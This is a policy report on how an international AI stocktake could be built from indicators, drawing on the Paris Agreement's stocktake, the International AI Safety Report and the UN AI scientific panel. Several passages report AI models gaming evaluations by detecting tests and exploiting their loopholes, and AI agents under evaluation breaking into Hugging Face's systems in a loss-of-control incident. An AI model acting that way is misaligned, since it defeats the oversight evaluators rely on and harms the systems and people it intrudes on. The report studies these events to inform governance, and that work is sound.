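# Designing a Global AI Stocktake from Indicators Rather Than an End Goal

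## What a global stocktake is and what an AI version would lack

A global stocktake is a periodic international review of how the world is doing on a shared problem, held so that governments can use the results in their next round of national pledges. The term comes from climate diplomacy. Countries that joined the 2015 Paris Agreement write their own climate pledges, known as nationally determined contributions. Every five years, starting in 2023, they review together how far they have come towards the agreement's temperature goals. Artificial intelligence has no equivalent. Governments, companies and UN bodies publish a growing number of AI declarations and assessments, and a few authors have outlined regular international monitoring, but nobody has combined these into a cycle that begins and ends with national pledges.

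Diplomats call that cycle pledge-and-review. Each government sets its own commitments and reports at intervals on what it has done. All the parties then go through a common review, after which each government pledges again, ideally for more than last time. A government that misses its target usually faces no court or sanction. Any pressure to meet the target comes from knowing that in a few years it will have to present its figures publicly alongside those of other countries.

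Climate negotiators settled on this design after a stricter one had failed. Perlo (2025) recounts this history in *After Paris*, which compares the AI summits with the UN climate conferences. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 legally obliged industrialised countries to cut emissions. The United States never ratified it, partly because China, as a developing country, had no cuts to make, and many of the countries that did join missed their 2012 targets. The Paris Agreement took 21 years of conferences to reach, and its core emissions cuts are non-binding. Perlo calls it "meager" and wants AI negotiators to start on binding agreements at once. But the same history supports the opposite lesson about as well, since the United States stayed out of the binding treaty.

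### Indicators, targets and reference points

A review has to compare something with something, and three words help to keep track of what.

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures the same way over time to show the state of something, such as the temperature of a patient with a fever. If the thermometer reads 38.6 °C, that reading alone does not determine what the temperature should be. The doctor wants it below 37.5 °C, and that is a target. In a treaty, a target is a value of the indicator that the parties have agreed to reach or not to exceed. If the thermometer read 39.5 °C last week, that earlier reading is useful because it shows that the fever has fallen, but it is not a target because nobody wants to return to it.

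A reference point is anything an indicator is compared with, such as the doctor's 37.5 °C or last week's 39.5 °C. It can also be a promise, the best current practice elsewhere, or an estimate of what the situation needs.

The assessment depends on the reference point. A patient can be improving compared with last week but still ill by the doctor's value for a healthy temperature. A nurse who didn't know that value could report the improvement with full confidence, but couldn't tell whether the patient was still ill. She would also have to use the same kind of thermometer in the same place each time, or the improvement might be an artefact of the measurement.

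AI has no agreed measure of total risk and no agreed limit on it. The closest thing to a candidate limit is a cap on compute, the computing power used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose first thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

### What governments and companies have agreed by the end of 2026

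*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports 2,220 AI-governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025, with 118 countries outside the existing international ones.

Much of what states have signed together on AI is declaratory. The AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025) each ended in a statement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, classes these statements as voluntary outcomes. Perlo notes that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. Companies' promises are also voluntary. The Seoul summit produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a frontier safety framework, a plan for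 the tests and protections the company will apply as its models become more capable. China's AI Industry Alliance has also issued commitments. In September 2026, several American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a further voluntary agreement at the White House.

One treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, does bind its parties. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law across the life of an AI system. It sets common obligations, unlike the Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own commitment and later submits a new one.

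The UN has built the parts that look most like a stocktake. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven domains and warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. (A separate expert group writes the International AI Safety Report.) Days later the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the only forum that includes all 193 member states, met for the first time, in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations on the ground that doing so would politicise the evidence. A stocktake is periodic by definition, but according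 to the briefing, the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year remit.

The panel may already be growing less reticent. In its first thematic report, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), it urges governments to act before the science is settled, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

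Outside the UN, the forums are smaller or split between rival camps. The G7 countries have a reporting framework for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process. They updated it in May 2026 but left it out of their leaders' summit texts in June. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization has 29 signatory countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw it as closer to a public relations exercise than to a set of clear commitments, and pointed out that no Western country had signed. They also doubted that the UN would make much progress unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

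The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described its aims before the leaders met in Shenzhen. They included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Information on both would be useful to a stocktake, but the two governments need not share it with anyone else. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump said at the regional summit in the same city that he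 opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Multilateral talks went more slowly. A UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with countries agreeing to work on a possible accord until 2028 but not committing to binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision, as the Associated Press explained in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. A global AI review that needed consensus on its findings would have the same weakness. Two days later, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the summit closed with a call for states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It also reports a message from President Macron that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for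 AI Security.

Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress", 2026), published earlier the same month, cites a project called AI100. The headline's harsh verdict is hard to confirm or dispute because nobody has agreed what to measure progress against.

At the end of 2026, the world has declarations, company promises, scientific assessments and a forum for discussion, but no treaty under which countries make national AI pledges. An AI stocktake held next year could describe the state of the world, but it could not add up national pledges or inform the next round of them.

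### The proposals that come nearest

The World Internet Conference report goes furthest towards regular monitoring. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and universities in several countries. The report proposes a cross-border technology monitoring network, within the UN or a similar framework, whose members would share information about the most advanced models' capabilities and about safety incidents. Countries would also regularly run joint tests of those models' capabilities and risks and publish the results. The report also recommends a common risk classification modelled on the scale for nuclear accidents, and cross-border reporting on high-risk models.

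The proposed network would have most of the components of a stocktake, but the proposal does not specify which quantities to track or how often "regularly" is. It lists the lack of relevant indicators among the problems to solve. It presents the results as a source of shared understanding and early warning, with no link to national pledges, but suggests that a UN platform could later introduce obligations for states through conventions.

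Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, want the Global Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. The relevant one here is the first, a common framework for testing frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of the day), with shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements. Governments would learn about models and developers from it, but much less about the condition of the world. Camelli and de Mooij also describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, yet their timetable has it consolidating a negotiated text within 24 months, so states would have to change the Dialogue's purpose.

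Some treaty proposals include a narrower periodic review. Scholefield and colleagues cite a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revisit a cap on training compute, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing about compute thresholds in general, think a revision every couple of months may be necessary. Scholefield and colleagues' own treaty would require audits above a compute threshold, under a network of AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) with authority to pause development. All of these reviews maintain an existing limit, so they presuppose the agreement that AI lacks. But if a cap can become outdated within months, a five-year cycle like the Paris Agreement's looks far too slow for AI.

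Two later proposals focus on incidents and comparability. About 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have asked for an international body to oversee incident reporting and containment standards for AI systems with cyber capabilities. It would also keep a repository of major cyber incidents for study and publication, according to IRIB News' *هشدار ۴۰۰ محقق جهانی*, an Iranian retelling of a Reuters story. This would at least provide a count of incidents, though it would cover little beyond this one kind. At Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. Indicators depend on comparable assessments, but so far he has called only for talks about them.

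Between them these proposals touch on most of what a regular AI review could plausibly track. Five measures are worth examining:

- Capability trends would show how the most advanced models' performance changes from one review to the next.
- Incident counts would show how often AI systems cause serious harm, or come close to it.
- Measures of safeguards would show what protections developers have in place and how well those hold up when someone tries to get round them.
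- Institute capacity would show whether AI safety institutes have the staff, money and access to models that their work requires.
- Concentration of computing power would show how much of the world's AI compute sits with a few countries and companies.

These five have no common unit, and nobody has a defensible way to combine them into one figure for AI risk. Each can at least be compared with its own past value, and some with a promise or the best current practice.

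Whether governments would care about an AI stocktake is less certain. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific assessments of climate and biodiversity have spurred collective action when they combined scientific credibility with political legitimacy. He adds that institutions that lose this balance decline. But governments later agreed on an end goal for climate, so his example leaves open whether a review without one can inform governments or press them to do more.

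## How the 2023 Paris Agreement stocktake worked

The Paris Agreement's member countries finished their first global stocktake in Dubai in December 2023, after two years of work. The process began with a call for documents and ended with a political decision of 196 numbered paragraphs. Parts of that decision would make no sense without the agreement's temperature goal, but much of it would make sense without it, and that part is the more useful model for AI.

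### The treaty article and the 2018 rules

The stocktake was created by Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, which requires member countries to assess their collective progress on mitigation (cutting emissions), adaptation (coping with the warming that happens anyway) and support (the money, technology and training that poorer countries need). The outcome "shall inform" governments when they update their pledges, so each government is free to decide how to use it.

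Governments settled the practical details of the stocktake in December 2018 in Katowice, Poland, in decision 19/CMA.1. The CMA is the annual meeting of the Paris Agreement's members, held during the climate conference (COP) of its parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The rules split each five-year cycle into three phases: information collection, technical assessment and a political phase called "consideration of outputs". Governments control the process, though companies, cities and campaign groups can take part. The results cannot single out any country.

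The same rules listed the subjects to assess, including emissions, the combined effect of national pledges, adaptation, finance and fairness. They also listed the permitted sources, including national reports, submissions from observers, and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments agreed on these lists five years before they saw the results, which made it harder for anyone to pick flattering measures afterwards.

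### Three phases in two years

Collection of inputs started in November 2021, according to *Key findings from the Technical Dialogue of the first Global Stocktake* (Winkler and Akhtar, 2023). The rules made the chairs of two standing committees, the subsidiary bodies for scientific advice and for implementation, responsible for requesting inputs. The secretariat had to compile the inputs and write four synthesis reports, on emissions, adaptation, the overall effect of the pledges, and finance and support. It also had to hold a webinar on how it added up the national figures. The deadline for inputs was six months before the political phase, except for critical information that emerged later.

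Harald Winkler and Farhan Akhtar then co-facilitated the technical assessment. The rules required one co-facilitator from a developing country and one from a developed country. They worked mainly through the technical dialogue, a series of round tables and workshops where government delegates discussed the inputs with experts and with each other. It met three times between June 2022 and June 2023. The last meeting took 65 hours, according to UNFCCC's *Summary report following the third meeting of the technical dialogue* (2023). Better Climate Governance (2024), whose researchers observed all three sessions and spoke with a dozen participants, credits the pair with taking seriously their instruction to learn by doing.

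The co-facilitators, Winkler and Akhtar, published their synthesis report on 8 September 2023. It has 17 key findings (Climate Action, *Implementation must accelerate, to make progress towards the Paris Agreement Goals*). They were responsible for the wording, so they could write plainly without first getting every government to agree.

A high-level committee made up of the conference presidencies and the chairs of the subsidiary bodies chaired the political phase. *Technical Dialogue of the first global stocktake* (Winkler and Akhtar, 2023) lists Wael Aboulmagd of Egypt and Adnan Amin of the United Arab Emirates among its members. The 2018 rules called for only events to discuss the findings, a summary of the key political messages, and a reference to the results in a decision or a declaration. Governments could have stopped at a short text that took note of the experts' report, but they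 negotiated a long one.

The drafting went quickly. On 1 December 2023, the negotiations' co-chairs circulated a starting text under their own authority, UNFCCC's *Matters relating to the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement* (2023), with placeholders where governments disagreed. The COP28 president issued a draft on 11 December and a final proposal, UNFCCC's *First global stocktake* (2023), on 13 December. The final proposal still had "xx" in place of a new dialogue's name. It became decision 1/CMA.5.

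### What changed between the experts' report and the decision

The change is clearest on fossil fuels. The synthesis report, UNFCCC's *Technical dialogue of the first global stocktake* (2023), described "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels" (those burned without capturing the emissions) as indispensable. Governments replaced this with a call for countries to contribute, in nationally determined ways, to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". They also promoted carbon capture and recognised a role for "transitional fuels". The new wording is weaker, except that it also covers fossil fuels burned with carbon capture.

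The co-facilitators had reported that global emissions need to peak between 2020 and 2025. Governments repeated the dates but stressed that they came from modelled pathways and assumptions and did not apply to every country. Governments also expressed concern about the 2030 emissions gap but left out the experts' estimate of its size in tonnes. They kept the figures for the emissions cuts needed to limit warming to 1.5 °C, which are 43 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2035, compared with 2019.

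Governments were also more precise about energy than the experts had been. The synthesis report's key finding on energy recommends scaling up renewables without giving a figure, while the decision calls for tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030 and doubling the annual rate of improvement in energy efficiency.

The tripling figure came from the 1.5 °C Scenario of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), as Evwind's *Tracking progress toward tripling renewable energy capacity and doubling energy efficiency* explains. To build a scenario like this, modellers start from the temperature limit and work backwards to an energy system that would respect it. They can then compare that system's renewable capacity in 2030 with today's. A month before COP28, the summit's presidency, IRENA and an industry alliance published a joint report that put the 2030 figure at a minimum of 11,000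 gigawatts, according to Khaleej Times. Dividing by three gives a starting point of roughly 3,700 gigawatts.

The number therefore depends on the temperature goal, but anyone with the data can count gigawatts without referring to that goal. They do need a baseline, and the decision includes neither the 11,000 figure nor a base year. At COP30 in 2025, countries committed to tripling adaptation finance by 2035, also without a baseline, and a year later they failed to agree on one or on a way to track the commitment, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). A promise to halve serious AI incidents would immediately face the same problem.

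After countries adopted the Dubai text, some voiced reservations about both the process and the substance, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group. Several developing countries put on record that they read the mitigation section as requiring developed countries to lead and to pay.

### Which results needed the temperature goal

The emissions gap can't be calculated without the temperature goal, because it is the difference between the emissions that national pledges imply and those in modelled pathways to 1.5 °C or 2 °C. For 1.5 °C, the co-facilitators put the gap in 2030 at 20.3 to 23.9 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. The remaining carbon budget and the 43 per cent cut also depend on the goal, and AI has no counterpart to any of the three.

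The same report also identified an implementation gap, which is how far countries' present policies fall short of the targets they have set themselves. This gap can be measured without judging whether the targets are good enough. A review could check the promises in developers' frontier safety frameworks in the same way.

Much of the finance assessment also compares performance with a promise, which can be done without reference to a temperature goal. Developed countries had promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They reached $89.6 billion in 2021, and the decision records "deep regret" that they had missed the target. *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025), by the US climate think tank C2ES, cites OECD figures showing that they met it in 2022. The measurement is weak because governments define climate finance differently, as the decision acknowledges.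 Some of the other finance figures do depend on the temperature goal, such as the $4.3 trillion a year that clean energy needs if the world is to reach net zero by 2050.

On adaptation, the decision mostly reports counts. At the time of the stocktake, 51 countries had submitted national adaptation plans, and a third of the world had no access to early-warning and climate information services. How much adaptation is enough depends on how hot the world gets, but it is clear even without a temperature limit that every country should have storm warnings. Governments set a target of warning systems everywhere by 2027. An AI review could similarly count the countries that can call on a body able to test frontier models.

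The technology findings don't depend on a temperature goal either, but they are vague. Governments noted "persistent gaps" and uneven adoption but gave no figures, so it will be hard to tell at the second stocktake whether anything has improved.

### The second stocktake

Governments launched the second stocktake on 18 November 2026 at COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (2026). Information collection has begun, and the political phase is due to end at the November 2028 climate conference.

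The parties had planned to agree on improvements to the stocktake procedure by November 2024, but they missed that date and made little progress the following June. C2ES's *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025) describes their disagreements, including whether to hold two or three technical dialogues, whether the phases should overlap, and who should sit on the high-level committee.

The longest-running dispute is about the timing of the science. The IPCC publishes its major assessments every five to seven years and governments take stock every five, so the two schedules don't stay aligned. The last assessment came out between 2021 and 2023, in parallel with the first stocktake. C2ES expects the next synthesis report by late 2029, about a year after the second stocktake ends. Some governments wanted to ask the IPCC to adjust its schedule. At COP31, several vulnerable countries were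 still pressing for its next major reports to arrive in time, while Russia, Saudi Arabia and China argued that the schedule was too compressed and could keep scientists from developing countries from participating fully. This objection is convenient for large fossil-fuel producers, but a faster schedule does make participation harder.

At COP30, governments adopted a decision on the procedure, 3/CMA.7, which changes little. They recognised the "critical importance" of the IPCC's work but did not ask for it by a particular date. They requested enough time for each phase and better online access to the inputs. They did not change the number of technical dialogues or the make-up of the committee, so the 2018 rules still apply.

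Governments found it almost as hard to follow up on the first stocktake. The decision had set up a dialogue on implementing the results but placed it in the finance section, so some governments concluded that the dialogue was about finance and others that it covered all the results. According to C2ES, there was also a worry that discussing all the results every year would amount to a "mini-stocktake" that nobody had agreed to. In 2025, governments agreed to hold two sessions of the dialogue, in 2026 and 2027. They also agreed to end a separate annual dialogue on how the results were shaping new pledges, after a last session in June 2026.

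COP31 closed on 22 November without an overarching political agreement, though governments adopted decisions on separate agenda items. One of the main disputes was whether to reaffirm the 2023 wording on fossil fuels, which every government had accepted at the time. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the final draft left the wording out and that the EU refused to endorse the text, calling on the conference to build on the first stocktake's results. The 2023 decision still stands, although COP31 did not reaffirm that wording.

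### The AI counterpart of each phase

AI already has rough equivalents of some parts of this process, mostly the middle phases, which the table lists. The comparison is this report's own analysis, since no government has proposed an AI process with these phases.

| Part of the climate stocktake | AI counterpart | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate: Article 14 and the 2018 rules | A treaty clause or UN resolution that orders regular reviews | The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both on short mandates | A lasting mandate for a review, with agreed subjects and sources |
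| Information collection | A call for data on models, incidents, safeguards, institutes and compute | Companies' frontier safety frameworks; the G7's reporting framework for developers | National reports in a common format, and an office with the job of compiling them |
| Technical assessment | Experts and governments go through the evidence together, and the experts publish a synthesis | The UN panel's reports; the International AI Safety Report | The same indicators in every edition |
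| Political consideration | Governments draw conclusions and adopt them | The Global Dialogue | A body with authority to adopt conclusions |
| Next round of pledges | Governments revise their national AI pledges | Voluntary promises, mostly from companies | The pledges themselves |

National reports would probably be the hardest part of the climate stocktake to reproduce for AI. The climate secretariat can add up emissions because every country reports them under common guidance. A few companies hold much of the relevant information about AI, and most governments would have little to report about frontier models beyond their own use of them. A useful AI collection phase would have to gather testing results and incident reports from countries that host developers, and perhaps information on access and harm from the others.

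The lack of a political body matters less at first. Winkler and Akhtar's report was useful before governments had negotiated any of it. An AI process could run for a few years on expert reports that governments discuss but don't adopt, though it would depend on governments choosing to act on them.

### How often to review

A five-year cycle is workable for climate because the main figures change slowly. According to the UNFCCC text, the pledges in place in 2023 would have cut emissions by an average of 2 per cent between 2019 and 2030, so a two-year-old figure was still nearly right.

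National pledges came long after the evidence was collected. The stocktake took inputs from late 2021 until about mid-2023. New pledges were due in February 2025, but only 64 countries had submitted theirs by late October of that year, when the evidence was two to four years old. If governments made AI pledges now, at the end of 2026, with the same lag, they would be relying on evidence from between late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 2024. They would not look again until 2031, and a quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years.

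Some AI measures change more slowly. The number of countries with a working AI safety institute might change by only a handful in a year, and laws take longer to pass than models take to develop. A fixed cycle also has advantages whatever the pace of change. Governments know the date in advance, which lets small delegations prepare. Pledges fall due together, so it is obvious who has not made one. The case against a five-year cycle for AI is strong, but a shorter cycle could still have fixed dates.

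An annual report would solve most of the problem with capability data. Climate governance already has annual reports, such as the finance reports that a UNFCCC committee has produced each year. They work partly because nobody has to negotiate a new global deal around them. When governments tried in 2024 to adopt a decision on the report of the first annual stocktake dialogue, they could not agree on whether to include its messages. An annual AI report should therefore be published under its authors' names, without waiting for governments to adopt it. This would make the report easier for governments to ignore, and even a year may be too long between revisions of a compute cap.

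Short updates could cover the months between full reviews. A serious incident or an unexpected jump in model capabilities would prompt a few pages on what had happened and which earlier findings no longer held. The climate rules have a limited version of this, an exception for critical information that arrives after the deadline, but they don't define "critical", which an AI process would have to do. If governments had to agree each time that an event was serious enough, the country where it happened could delay the update, so the experts should decide, using criteria published in advance. A review that consisted only of updates would cover dramatic events at length but include very little on slow changes such as the concentration of compute.

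The three fit together reasonably well if each does a different job. Experts would report on the same indicators every year and publish updates when events required them. Governments would meet on fixed dates to draw conclusions and to revise their AI pledges, if they ever make any. Meeting every two years seems about right. Paris Agreement countries already must submit national progress reports that often, so the reporting burden would be familiar, although many developing countries have needed outside money to produce the reports.

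## The International AI Safety Report as a prototype

The International AI Safety Report, an annual expert report, could do much of the technical work of a stocktake. Independent researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, write the report and have published two editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. It is the closest thing AI has to a prototype, and its writers could fix several of its weaknesses without government approval.

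### How the report came about

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides a secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, shares the secretariat role.

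Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated one member of the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include China but not the United States, which is awkward because so many frontier developers are American, though many of the report's writers and reviewers work at American universities.

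The writing team has more than 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The company reviewers for 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bengio and colleagues incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, so a government whose nominee disliked a passage could object to it but not remove it. The report contains no policy recommendations.

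No treaty or permanent organisation backs the series. The summit governments gave it a mandate, but it relies heavily on British support, so a change in the British government's priorities could put it at risk.

### The updates between editions

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it was only about two months behind when it came out. That is fast for a 220-page document. But if the third edition appears in early 2027, people consulting the 2026 edition just beforehand will be using evidence more than a year old.

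Bengio's team ran into this problem in its first year and began to issue shorter reports called Key Updates. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in October, Bengio (2025) explained that significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". The update covered new training techniques that let models reason step by step and work alone for longer, and what this meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. The second, a month later, covered safeguards. Bengio (2025) reported better methods for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but also that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

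The team defended the change in an opinion piece, writing that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report" (quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*).

The updates are useful, but each covers a theme that the writers picked. Both came out in the autumn, so readers waited from January to October for the first one. A stocktake would also need a short list of figures that experts restate on fixed dates, even when nothing major has happened.

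### Which numbers can be compared from year to year

The 2026 edition is full of numbers, but very few of them form a series.

The best candidate is task length. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now reliably finish some coding jobs that take a programmer roughly 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. This measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Because both years' figures use the same unit, they can be compared, and they imply at least a tripling in 12 months, or a doubling time of seven and a half months or less. That roughly agrees with the four to seven months that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body, cites from one study. However, the summary does not say what success rate counts as "reliably", and a model's time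 horizon is much shorter at a 90% success rate than at 50%. Next year's writers would need to use the same rate or recalculate the old figure.

Adoption is harder to follow. The 2026 edition's list of developments says at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, while its introduction says almost a billion use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. Five months later, the UN panel reported over a billion weekly users of conversational AI. These figures describe three different groups of users, so a chart combining them would reflect changes in wording as well as growth in use. The list of developments also gives no figure for the previous year, only the observation that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer.

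The count of safety frameworks has a different flaw. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. This count leaves out a company that wrote a good framework in 2024 and didn't change it, but includes one that weakened its framework in 2025. If the count fell to 8 in 2026, readers couldn't tell whether companies had lost interest or had finished writing their frameworks. The number of frontier developers with a framework in force on 31 December would be a better indicator and hardly more work to collect.

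Forecasts are new in the 2026 edition. The OECD developed four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, helped produce capability forecasts. Later editions could compare the capability forecasts with what happened, which would give an AI review a reference point that needs no political agreement. If models in 2027 passed the level forecasters had expected for 2028, governments would learn that their plans probably assumed too slow a timetable. The OECD scenarios are less suited to this comparison because they range from stagnation to accelerating progress, so one of them is almost certain to look right.

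Other figures may never be measured again. In one competition, for example, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. This is striking evidence of what agents can do, but it becomes an indicator only if someone runs a comparable competition again. The 2026 edition also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems.

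Of the main series in the 2026 edition, only task length comes with a usable figure for the year before. This is not really a failing in a scientific synthesis, whose writers are supposed to use the best evidence available, even as that evidence changes. But a stocktake needs figures it can compare over time, so it sometimes has to keep a mediocre measure because earlier data exist for it.

### The evidence dilemma

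Bengio and colleagues organised the 2026 edition around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain new capabilities quickly, but evidence about the risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

The delay builds up in stages. After developers release a model with a new ability, it takes time for criminals to find a use for it, for victims or investigators to notice, and for researchers to collect enough cases to establish a pattern. Only then can a synthesis assess the research, and by then the developers may have replaced the model. AI-assisted fraud has been through the early stages but not the later ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, its occurrence is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

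Testing a model before its release should shorten the delay, but more testing will not necessarily bring better evidence. It has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability can go undetected.

In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release. A government could likewise take precautions when it cannot rule out a serious risk, although it would have to accept that some of them would prove unnecessary.

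The two expert bodies' statements on loss of control show how quickly a finding can become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, though they were improving in relevant areas. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. On 21 September, the UN panel published a brief on the breach. Bengio, who also co-chairs that panel, said that the three conditions for losing control were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

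The February edition and the September brief define loss of control differently, which explains some of the apparent reversal within eight months. In the February edition, the term meant AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), includes any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a much easier definition to meet. Some of the change also reflects events in the world, but nobody can say how much without a shared definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

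A periodic review can make early action less risky, although it cannot make evidence arrive sooner. A bad rule is most likely to become entrenched when nobody has set a date for revising it, and under periodic review a government that adopts a provisional rule knows when it will next have to reconsider it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN panel has a stronger mandate than the Safety Report. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting where the panel presents its findings.

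The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, which matters in practice because the panel includes people from the AI industry, such as Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

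Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also advised on the 2026 Safety Report. The overlap helps the two groups divide the work, but it also makes agreement between them weaker confirmation than it looks.

The resolution requires one summary report a year and allows shorter thematic briefs. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they cannot cover military uses of AI. Members started work in February 2026 and produced the preliminary report within five months. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

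The panel covers a wider subject than the Safety Report. It examines AI's benefits as well as its risks, and devotes considerable space to countries that use AI but do not build it. Its preliminary report also has more figures that could be updated regularly. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel took these numbers from organisations that already collect them, so it could report the same measures again in 2027.

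The Dialogue gives the panel a regular audience for at most two days a year, alongside other UN meetings. The Dialogue has its own two co-chairs, who write a summary of each session. After the 2027 session, they will also consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly may decide during that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

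Funding is another weak point. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. This may be enough to bring 40 experts together and publish their work, but it would hardly pay for collecting data from 193 countries.

### How close each comes to a stocktake

The ratings in this table are an outside judgement of how much each body could already contribute to a stocktake, since neither claims to be one.

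| What a stocktake requires | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
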